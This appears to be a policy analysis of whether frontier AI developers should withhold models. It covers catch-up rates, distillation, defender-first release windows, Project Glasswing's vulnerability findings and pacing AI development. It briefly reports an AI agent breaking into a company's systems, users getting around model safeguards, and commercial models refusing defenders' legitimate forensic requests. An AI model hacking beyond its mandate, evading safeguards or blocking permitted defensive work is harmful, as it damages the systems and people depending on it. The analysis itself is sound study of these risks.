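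Harder tests of GLM-5.3 gave mixed results. Irregular, a security research firm, found that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports both figures. It also reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's own restricted Mythos model. It cites an estimate by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems.

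The nine-month figure is a forecast from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article starts from Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September, and suggests the gap could grow to nine months if new defences against distillation slow Chinese developers further. The article does not show how nine months was calculated. The closest measurement it mentions is Epoch AI's, which put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

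The article also compares Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This 18-point gap can't be compared with the June gap between Fable 5 and GLM-5.2, which was half as large, because Artificial Analysis changed the index in between.

There is still good reason to think the lag could grow. Reuters reported that Z.ai postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips after the American government tightened its rules on renting them out from data centres elsewhere in Asia. Such a shortage mainly affects future models, and can't remove skills that GLM-5.3 already had when Z.ai released it in August.

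Z.ai says in *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from *post-training*, the training a developer does after building the base. The company says this more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploit-building tests. A developer short of chips may therefore still be able to improve its models' hacking ability without training a new base model. The better-supported estimate of the lag in hacking is four to seven months, and nobody had yet measured a general lag of nine months.

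### How rivals catch up

Withholding a model helps preserve a lead only if it slows the ways rivals catch up. If rivals can catch up by any of several independent routes, the overall catch-up rate is the sum of the rates for each. If the total is 2 a year, the expected lead is six months. If distillation accounts for half of that rate and withholding the model prevents it, the expected lead grows to a year. If distillation accounts for a quarter, the expected lead grows to only eight months.

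Withholding a model is most effective against distillation, because a follower can't train on answers it never sees. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable's answers to train Kimi K3. Several leading Chinese developers deny relying on distillation. Fable 5 had been on sale for 37 days when Kimi K3 came out, so if the accusation is right, a follower can gain some of a new model's progress within weeks of its release.

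A developer may not have to withhold the whole model to keep its lead. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 did badly at building exploits because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, leaving few examples of that skill to copy. This fits the results, but so does the simpler explanation that building exploits is harder than most of what general benchmarks test.

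In April 2026, a White House memorandum claimed that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. A developer can also keep improving a distilled model through its own training. Blocking some of the answers used for distillation therefore delays a follower but does not permanently limit its model's performance.

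Withholding a capability does little to stop other developers from discovering it independently, although secrecy can keep them from knowing in advance that it works. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and hid most of that reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on mathematics and coding tests, and published its training method. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had also used distillation, so R1 may not have been entirely independent. But other developers could already see from o1's public results that the approach was worth pursuing.

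Withholding a capability does not protect it from spies, as the Americans found with the proximity fuze. It may even encourage theft, because a rival that can't buy the capability has more reason to steal it. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. He had copied the files while working there, and Google was not selling the information in them.

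Withholding a model does not stop the people who made it from leaving and building a rival. Dario Amodei and several colleagues worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI before they left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus later overtook GPT-4, which had led Epoch AI's index for a year. Withholding a model can even speed up departures, if people leave because their employer won't release what they have built.

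### GPT-2 and the published recipe

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text and had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released only a version with about a twelfth as many parameters and withheld the full model, the training code and the data. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

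By then others had built comparable models. In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI described Grover, a model the same size as the full GPT-2 that wrote and detected fake news. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, released their own replication of the full GPT-2. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and reported scores similar to the original's on most of the tests they ran.

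OpenAI kept the full GPT-2 model from the public for nearly nine months, but its lead lasted only about six. Withholding the model prevented anyone from downloading or distilling it during that time. Gokaslan and Cohen could still reproduce it because OpenAI had published a paper explaining the design and how it had collected its training text from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. They gathered similar text and followed the paper.

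There is little sign that delaying GPT-2's release harmed OpenAI. It was not selling the model, and it announced the much larger GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI could have protected a lead better by hiding the method too, but it wanted other researchers to examine the risks, and they could hardly have done that without knowing what it had built.

### What researchers expect companies to do

A model that can help build its successor gives its owner a stronger reason for secrecy than GPT-2 did. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers whether companies would release such a model or keep it internal. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or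 at non-profits.

Twenty gave a clear answer. Ten expected companies to keep the model internal, four expected a public release, and six gave more qualified answers, such as that companies would differ. The abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of the 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use. This prediction is broader, which may explain some of the difference.

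Field and colleagues also grouped the reasons people gave into categories, or *codes*, and counted the interviews in which each appeared:

| Reason to keep the model internal | Interviews | Reason to release it | Interviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preserving a competitive advantage | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Limited computing power | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Preventing copying or misuse | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |
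| | | Value of customers' specialised uses | 4 |
| | | Secrets will leak anyway | 3 |

These counts show which arguments came to mind and don't measure how strong the arguments are. The sample was small and not random, and ten participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. Field devised the codes alone, and the team used Anthropic's Claude to sort participants' positions into categories such as "internal" and "public".

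A company has a limited number of chips, and those serving customers can't run research at the same time. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If that is right, a company could prefer to keep its best model internal even if it didn't fear copying.

Internal use can also extend a lead. Suppose a developer is six months ahead, and its unreleased model makes its own research 20% faster. After a year, it has done work that would have taken 14.4 months at the old pace, so a rival still working at that pace is 8.4 months behind. If the developer had sold the model and the rival's research had sped up by 20% too, the rival would still need to do six months of work at the old pace to catch up to where the developer is, but could do it in five.

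But selling the model brings in money for more chips. In this example, those chips would have to make the developer's research about 28% faster again to leave it with the same 8.4-month lead. A young company that needs new investment every year may have to sell anyway. As a startup founder told Field and colleagues, "Holding a model back is expensive". The 20% speed-up is also fixed, so the lead grows steadily and does not compound as it can in the RAND model.

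A company can get some of the benefits of both deploying and withholding its best model by selling a weaker one. One participant expected developers to keep their largest model private and distil it into cheaper ones for customers. Rivals could then copy only the cheaper models, while the company earned revenue from them and used the best one for research. In that case, public indexes would understate the leader's lead, as Epoch AI warns.

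### What Google lost by waiting

Google had a capable chatbot well before ChatGPT and did not release it. In January 2020 it described a system called Meena, and in May 2021 it announced a successor, LaMDA. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on both, wanted to let the public use the technology. Google's managers thought it was not safe or accurate enough. The two men left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which let people talk to chatbots. In August 2022, Google began letting small groups try LaMDA in a restricted app.

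OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By one widely quoted estimate, it had 100 million monthly users within two months. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, running on a version of LaMDA. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bard opened to the public in March.

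The 18 months between Google's announcement of LaMDA and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT overstate Google's technical lead, because OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020. Although Google withheld LaMDA, it had also published much of the underlying research, including the 2017 paper on the *transformer*, the design that both GPT-3 and LaMDA use. OpenAI had likewise withheld GPT-2 while publishing much of the research behind it.

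Google kept the capability itself despite waiting to deploy it. It opened Bard less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, which would have been difficult without LaMDA. By November 2025, its Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on Epoch AI's index. Its search advertising revenue rose from about $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024, although many people had expected chatbots to destroy it.

Google did lose the chance to make its chatbot the one people tried first. In late 2025, OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, while Google reported about 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app. ChatGPT's early release had won a large audience that stayed after rivals matched the technology, the kind of lasting gain that premise 4 requires.

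Google might not have won ChatGPT's audience by releasing LaMDA in 2021. People forgave errors in ChatGPT, which OpenAI called a research preview, but Google's search users expected correct answers. In November 2022, Meta withdrew the public demo of its scientific language model Galactica after three days, when users found it inventing facts. LaMDA might have met the same reaction.

The cost of losing Shazeer and De Freitas is easier to estimate. In August 2024, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring both men back. That was a large sum for two researchers and a licence, but it was less than 3% of Alphabet's profit for the year. Google could withstand the delay because it had its own chips, a profitable business and many other researchers. A smaller company that withheld its only good product for as long might have failed before it could catch up.

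## Whom a withheld model delays

Google lost an audience by delaying, but a developer may also withhold a model to protect other people. If a model can break into hospitals' computers, its developer will want hospitals to be ready before criminals get an equally capable one. The time defenders have to prepare runs out when criminals get such a model.

The use-it-or-lose-it argument works well here if "use" means defensive use. The exclusive value comes from defenders having the capability while attackers lack it. Systems that defenders repair during that time stay repaired after attackers catch up, which is the lasting gain that premise 4 requires. But most defenders are members of the public, so withholding a model from the public also withholds it from most defenders.

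### Separate catch-up rates for attackers and defenders

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives attackers and defenders different catch-up rates. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, obtain an adequate substitute for the withheld model at a rate λ_S. They may steal the model, distil it, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign equivalent. Ordinary defenders, such as small companies and the volunteers who maintain free software, obtain one at a rate λ_D.

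If the discount rate is ρ, the average discounted time for which a group has the capability is

λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

A group's chance of having a substitute by a given time rises with λ, so withholding gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, attackers would have a 61% chance of having a substitute and defenders a 50% chance. Releasing the model would raise both to 100%, which adds 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders.

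That doesn't settle whether to release it. Many would-be attackers have little skill or money and almost no chance of finding a substitute, so a release gives them nearly the whole capability. The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them, so release still helps them slightly more than it helps defenders.

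Commey assumes that attackers and defenders obtain substitutes independently. In practice, a new open-weight model becomes available to both on the same day and raises both sides' rates of obtaining substitutes by about the same amount. The attackers' rate, λ_S, is then higher than the defenders' only if attackers have other routes that defenders lack, such as theft, or can make better use of what they download. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, which a state agency can afford and a small hospital probably can't.

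### Whether defenders finish in time

Suppose a defender-first window lasts for time τ, and the selected defenders put protection in place at rate μ. They benefit from the head start only if they finish before attackers get a substitute and before the window closes.

The chance that defenders finish in a short interval dt at time t is μe^(−μt) dt, and the chance that attackers still have nothing at that point is e^(−λ_S t). Multiplying these and adding up the results from time 0 to τ gives the chance that defenders finish in time:

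μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The fraction is the defenders' chance of winning a race with no time limit, and the second part is the chance that someone wins before the window closes.

Commey works through a case in which defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers need three months (λ_S = 4). A one-year window then protects the defenders in time only 11% of the time. Even a window that never closed would raise this to just one in nine. The same formula gives these chances for other one-year windows:

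| Defenders' average time to protection | Attackers need 3 months on average | Attackers need 6 months | Attackers need 1 year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| 6 months | 33% | 49% | 63% |
| 2 months | 60% | 75% | 86% |

If attackers need six months and defenders two years, keeping the window open forever raises the defenders' chance from 18% to only 20%. Helping the defenders finish in six months on average instead raises it to 49%. A developer with slow defenders should therefore try to speed them up before considering a longer window.

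### Which release policy wins

Commey compares four policies by their total effect on society, counting the benefits of access as well as the harm from attacks. The first is *controlled access*, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers or gives it only to approved users. The second is a defender-first window, in which defenders get access before the developer publishes the weights. The other two are publishing the weights immediately, with or without safeguards. Skilled users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, but many casual users will not.

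With Commey's starting values, a defender-first window of about 1.7 years is best, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, and repeated the exercise with wider ranges for each input. The table gives the share of combinations in which each policy was best:

| | Reference ranges | Wider ranges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
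| Defender-first window, then open weights | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With narrower ranges, controlled access won only 7.7% of the time. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the possibilities and did not estimate them from data, so these shares aren't probabilities. Somebody who wanted to defend controlled access could raise its share considerably by choosing wider ranges.

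The comparison is more useful for identifying which inputs matter. Controlled access did best in 2.5% of the combinations where misuse by unskilled attackers was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% where it was in the highest. Raising the speed of sophisticated attackers from the lowest quarter to the highest reduced that share only from 25.3% to 12.9%. So the number of people who would misuse an easily available model may matter more than whether λ_S is above λ_D.

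The four policies leave out an important option. In Commey's model, a defender-first window ends with publication of the weights, which nobody can undo. A company can instead end the window by selling access to a hosted model that blocks dangerous requests.

Commey also warns that a developer's ranking may differ from society's. Controlled access protects subscription revenue even if it doesn't make computers more secure, so a company can have a commercial reason to exaggerate the safety benefits of controlled access. It can also have a commercial reason to publish weights, such as weakening a competitor's product, while other people are harmed by any misuse.

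### Giving defenders a generation's head start

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) breaks the contest between attacker and defender into steps. The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, while the defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users then take about nine weeks to install the patch. The chance that a step succeeds in a given week depends on the AI model that side is using.

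The average time for a step is one divided by its weekly chance of success. For example, building an exploit has a 14% chance each week with Claude Opus 4.6 and a 26% chance with Claude Mythos Preview, so it takes about seven weeks with the older model and four with the newer one. Adding up the steps gives these averages for a single flaw:

| | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
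| Both use Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both use Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender uses Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving Mythos Preview to both sides doubles the attacker's lead, from about a week and a half to three weeks. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead. But a better model doesn't always favour the attacker. With the rates for GPT-4o, a much weaker model, the defender ships a patch after about 35 weeks and the attacker needs about 39.

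In the full game, the attacker can also build an exploit by comparing the patched software with the old version. Releasing a patch therefore reveals the flaw to anyone who studies the change, and users who haven't installed the patch may be in more danger than before.

Landolt and colleagues find that giving defenders the model first is best in 80–95% of their simulated cases. For Mythos Preview, they calculate that the best head start for defenders is 24 weeks, which cuts the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release.

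There are good reasons not to treat the 168-day window as a recommendation. The weekly chances came from five simulated experts, all versions of GPT-5.1 that had read benchmark results. The cost of delay came from the part of the range where a limited window is best, and a different cost would change the window's length. With one flaw instead of two, the window is 84 days.

More seriously, attackers in this game can't obtain an equivalent model until the developer releases its own. If their chance of catching up is the same each day and they take six months on average, there is a 60% chance that they catch up within 168 days. Once they did, the window would still delay unskilled attackers, but it would no longer protect anyone from the most capable ones.

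### Preparing without the model

Defenders can start preparing for a model before they have access to it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time they have to prepare an *adaptation buffer*. It begins when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and ends when that capability is widely available.

Toner doesn't think governments can keep a dangerous capability from spreading indefinitely, because reproducing a given level of performance quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming computer a few years later. Keeping the capability from everyone would then require increasingly intrusive controls. She prefers to use the time before it spreads for measures such as training the companies that run power grids, planning how to recover from large attacks and building better defensive software.

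A developer can lengthen the buffer by temporarily withholding a model, which delays the buffer's end, or by forecasting better, which lets it begin earlier. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rivals and can predict a dangerous capability six months before achieving it. If it warns the public at once, defenders get a year to prepare instead of six months. The warning may also encourage rivals, as the announcement of o1 did, so secrecy about a capability can help preserve the lead while hurting defenders.

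Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short. A new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, and some defences may take too long to build however urgently people work.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it off general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners.

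Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners. In early June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It chose most of them because a successful attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic initially bound its partners to confidentiality but lifted the restriction in May (ITPro, *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*), so organisations outside the programme could start learning from the partners' findings.

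### Finding flaws and fixing them

The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

By October the total was far higher. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* gives at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, and another 5,500 from Anthropic's scanning of open-source software. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the partners' figures came from only 33 organisations. Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher, but organisations that answered its survey may have found more than those that didn't.

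Repairs have been much slower. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a sceptical analysis from a company that tracks software flaws, examines Anthropic's public ledger of its open-source findings. The table sets its count beside two from Anthropic:

| Flaws counted | Number | Patches | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by 22 May | 530 | 75 | 14% |
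| Partners' findings from April to July, plus Anthropic's own up to October | About 134,500 | Over 9,300 | 7% |
| All findings in Anthropic's ledger on 2 November | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

The last figure makes the programme look worse than it was, because the ledger includes thousands of findings that Anthropic hadn't yet made public. The ledger also seems to omit some fixes, since VulnCheck could credit Anthropic with finding 442 publicly catalogued flaws, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. The trend is still discouraging, because in the eight weeks to 2 November the ledger gained almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

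Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only flaws already patched, it leaves out the slow ones that are still unpatched. Some open-source maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Some reports also aren't worth their time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer automated scanner and confirmed only six, all of low severity.

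Companies that repair their own code do better. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that any business could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. This suggests that defenders often lacked people to check and repair code, rather than a model that could find the flaws. If so, giving Mythos Preview to thousands more volunteers would not have raised μ by much, but paying people to write and test patches might have.

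### How long the head start lasted

By late May, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of the AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks. GPT-5.5's hacking skill had also jumped in April, and Kimi K3 succeeded once on one of the two simulations in July. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, 111 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing and within the 168-day window that Landolt and colleagues calculated.

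Kimi K3 still lagged far behind at building exploits, so the head start remained for some kinds of attack. But Anthropic had written on 2 June that it expected many other companies to have models in Mythos Preview's class "within 6 to 12 months", and one of them had partly caught up on the network test in less than two months.

Anthropic began selling a similar model itself without waiting for rivals to do so. On 9 June, nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards for general use. A week earlier, it had said its safeguards weren't yet strong enough to release Mythos-level hacking skills. Fable 5 therefore refused cybersecurity questions and passed them to weaker models, as Ferren describes in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. This gave the public most of the new model's abilities while Anthropic continued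 to withhold the most dangerous one.

The White House had hoped that American organisations would fix their software before adversaries got similar tools. According to Ferren, it changed course after reports that unauthorised people had used restricted models and that users could sometimes get around the safeguards on public ones. In mid-June, to delay foreign attackers, it barred foreigners from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, Anthropic's newer restricted model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, which also delayed American defenders for a time.

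By October, a successor to Fable 5 was available to everybody, with restrictions on security work. Anthropic also let vetted security teams apply for three levels of access to its strongest models, and moved Glasswing's members into the least restricted level. Mythos Preview had still not been generally released in mid-November.

Anthropic is shortening its disclosure deadline for serious flaws because others now find the same flaws independently more often, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). It has normally waited 90 days before publishing details of a serious flaw it has reported, and from January 2027 it will wait 30. The ledger offers some support, since findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November, but such a sudden rise is probably due partly to a change in record-keeping.

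### Whether the window protected anyone

VulnCheck identified only two of the 442 flaws as exploited by attackers, and doubts that the danger was ever as great as Anthropic claimed. But the low count is also consistent with a successful defender-first window, because defenders would have repaired the flaws before attackers could exploit them.

Telling them apart would require knowing how many computers were running repaired software when attackers first got an equivalent model. Anthropic and its partners have counted flaws and patches, but neither count gives this number. Landolt and colleagues use an industry average of 63 days for users to install a patch, but a hospital or power station may take far longer.

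The other date is even harder to establish. Independent testers can show when a published model matches Mythos Preview on a test, but a state agency that has stolen or built an equivalent is unlikely to announce it. So nobody can say what λ_S and μ were in 2026, or whether Glasswing's head start was long enough. Some partners did use the head start to make repairs, such as Firefox's 271 patches, that will remain useful when every attacker has a better model.

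### When safeguards stop the defenders

The selected defenders in Commey's model can use the capability freely, but in July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, couldn't use one freely when it most needed to.

After an AI agent broke into some of a company's systems, the company's staff sent more than 17,000 recorded events to commercial models to reconstruct the attack. Commey recounts that the models refused requests containing real attack commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own computers, so sensitive evidence stayed inside the company.

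This is a clear case in which controlled access delayed a defender and an open-weight model helped. It also shows that withholding a model from the public does not always prevent harm. OpenAI's investigation found that one of its internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible.

But this was only one incident. Hugging Face didn't name the providers or report how many hours the refusals cost, and nobody has measured how often such refusals block legitimate work. An attacker could have used GLM-5.2 just as easily. Hugging Face recommended that providers keep their safeguards and that defenders have their own approved model ready for emergencies. A developer could also give verified investigators emergency access with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic's new access levels partly do.

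### When rivals withhold too

Developers who argue for releasing a capability often assume that somebody else will release it soon anyway. In autumn 2026, several Chinese companies that might have released such capabilities limited their releases instead. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed some hacking functions from its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights, although earlier versions had been among the most downloaded in the world.

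This restraint may not have been entirely voluntary. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The companies may have been complying in advance or worried about misuse themselves. That month, security researchers said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Either way, λ_S depends partly on what other governments and companies decide, so a developer shouldn't treat a rival's release as inevitable.

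The effect is limited because Moonshot and Z.ai can't recall the weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. A company that removes hacking skills from a model before publishing it may also keep a stronger version, which its government could use.

Fewer open releases could widen the gap between attackers and ordinary defenders, because the defenders rely on them more. Suppose sophisticated attackers find substitutes for a withheld model at an average rate of 2 a year and ordinary defenders at 1.25 a year, with open-weight releases accounting for 1 a year in each case. If those releases stop, the attackers' average wait grows from six months to a year, while the defenders' grows from about ten months to four years.

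If defenders inside a one-year window need six months on average to protect themselves, their chance of finishing in time would rise from 49% to 63%. The developer's choice of whom to admit then matters more, because those it leaves out have fewer alternatives. In June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

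## Using a lead to go slower

A developer with a six-month lead can spend up to six extra months making its next model safer and still finish no later than its rivals. This argument shares a premise with "use it or lose it", that the lead won't last, but its conclusion is that the developer should use the lead to proceed more cautiously.

In 2026, people in the industry began calling this *pacing the frontier*. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers, in one country or worldwide, reach a given level of AI capability.

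### What a slowdown costs

Suppose a developer slows to a fraction f of its former pace for D months while its rivals carry on as before. It makes only fD months of progress, so it uses up

(1 − f)D

months of its lead. Half pace for eight months uses four months, so a developer that began six months ahead ends up two months ahead.

Stopping completely for four months uses the same amount of lead. Either way, the next model arrives four months later than it would have, and the developer gains four months for safety work. The choice of pace only determines how thinly it spreads the extra time. A developer could use up a six-month lead in any of these ways:

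| Pace | How long the lead lasts | Progress in that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped | 6 months | None |
| Half | 1 year | 6 months' worth |
| Three quarters | 2 years | 18 months' worth |
| Nine tenths | 5 years | 4½ years' worth |

The developer also has to decide when to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023. Models then could not deceive people in any significant way or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later models. He thinks current models are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal.

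This is a reason to save a lead for the stage when safety work is most useful, but the lead may be gone by then. If its expected length is six months and the catch-up rate is constant, it has a 14% chance of lasting a year, unless the developer renews it with better models. The use-it-or-lose-it argument therefore also applies to using a lead to go slower.

The developer also has to guess how long its lead is. If it thinks three months and nine months are equally likely, its average estimate is six months, but using four months for safety would still give it an even chance of falling behind.

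### If rivals copy, or AI does the research

Rivals may not keep their former pace when the leader slows down. If a share c of a rival's progress comes from copying the leader, and that share slows along with the leader, the slowdown uses only

(1 − c)(1 − f)D

months of lead. The leader loses less because it is no longer giving the rival as much to copy.

AI that speeds up its own development can change the result in either direction. In this table, the leader works for eight months at half the pace it otherwise would. A pace of 1 is the speed at which both sides worked before AI began to help, and the lead is measured in months of work at that speed.

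| | Leader's pace | Rival's pace | Lead used in eight months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rival works independently | 0.5 | 1 | 4 months |
| Half of the rival's progress comes from copying | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 months |
| AI has doubled only the leader's speed | 1 | 1 | None |
| AI has doubled both sides' speed | 1 | 2 | 8 months |

The second row understates how much lead the slowdown uses in the first few months, because a rival can keep copying models the leader has already released. If this keeps the rival at full speed for four months, the slowdown uses three months of lead instead of two.

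If AI has doubled only the leader's speed, the leader can slow to half pace without losing ground for as long as that remains true. If AI has doubled its rival's speed too, slowing to half pace uses up a six-month lead in six months. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. Anthropic's American rivals also use AI in their research, so the last row probably fits its lead over them better than the third does.

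Faster research also makes each month of delay more useful for safety. Suppose a stage of development that used to take a year now takes three months. If the leader uses four months of its lead to extend that stage, researchers get seven months instead of three, more than twice as long. At the old speed, the same four months would have lengthened the stage by only a third. But the leader also gives up more by waiting, since a rival can now use those four months to do work that used to take 16.

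Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait before using a new model to help build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. A 90-day wait would set research back by less than 90 days, because researchers could keep using the previous model. The setback would be 15 days if the new model made research 20% faster, and 45 days if it doubled the speed.

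### How much lead there is to spend

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead.

These two claims are hard to satisfy together. Epoch AI puts the average American lead over Chinese developers at seven months, so using all of it would still leave Amodei at least five months short of a year. The rest would have to come from widening the lead or from China slowing down too, and he proposes both. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists measures he supports to protect the lead, including limits on selling China advanced chips and action against unauthorised distillation.

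A company that slows down alone has an even shorter lead to use, because its nearest rival is probably American. Freedom Bunker cites Amodei as saying that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If they slowed down together, none would lose ground to the others, and only their longer lead over China would limit how far they could slow down. In the first of Amodei's three steps, outside evaluators work inside each company and check that it is keeping its commitments. In the second, which is meant to make a joint slowdown possible, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits. The third is an agreement with China.

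Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, aims for an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It estimated that the lead was then "at least several months". Anthropic argues that Chinese developers stay close by getting around chip controls and distilling American models, and that stopping both would let the United States widen its lead. It cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

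A lead of 12 to 24 months would be about enough for Amodei's extra year or two. But Anthropic also wants the lead for other reasons. It says that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. The United States can't use the same month of its lead for safety and also keep it as protection against China. If it has a 12-month lead and wants to keep six months in reserve, it can use only six for safety.

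Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, which is a reason to check its claims. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives some independent support to the claim that a close race discourages caution. But if copying matters as much as Anthropic says, a slowdown should shrink the lead over China by less than the simple formula implies.

### A promise that depends on being ahead

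A company's own rules can also make caution depend on its lead. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it must add as its models become more dangerous. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

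This condition is sensible because a pause by the leader delays the most capable model in the world. If a company in third place stops, the two ahead of it will build the dangerous model about when they would have anyway, so the company loses influence and revenue while the world gains little safety.

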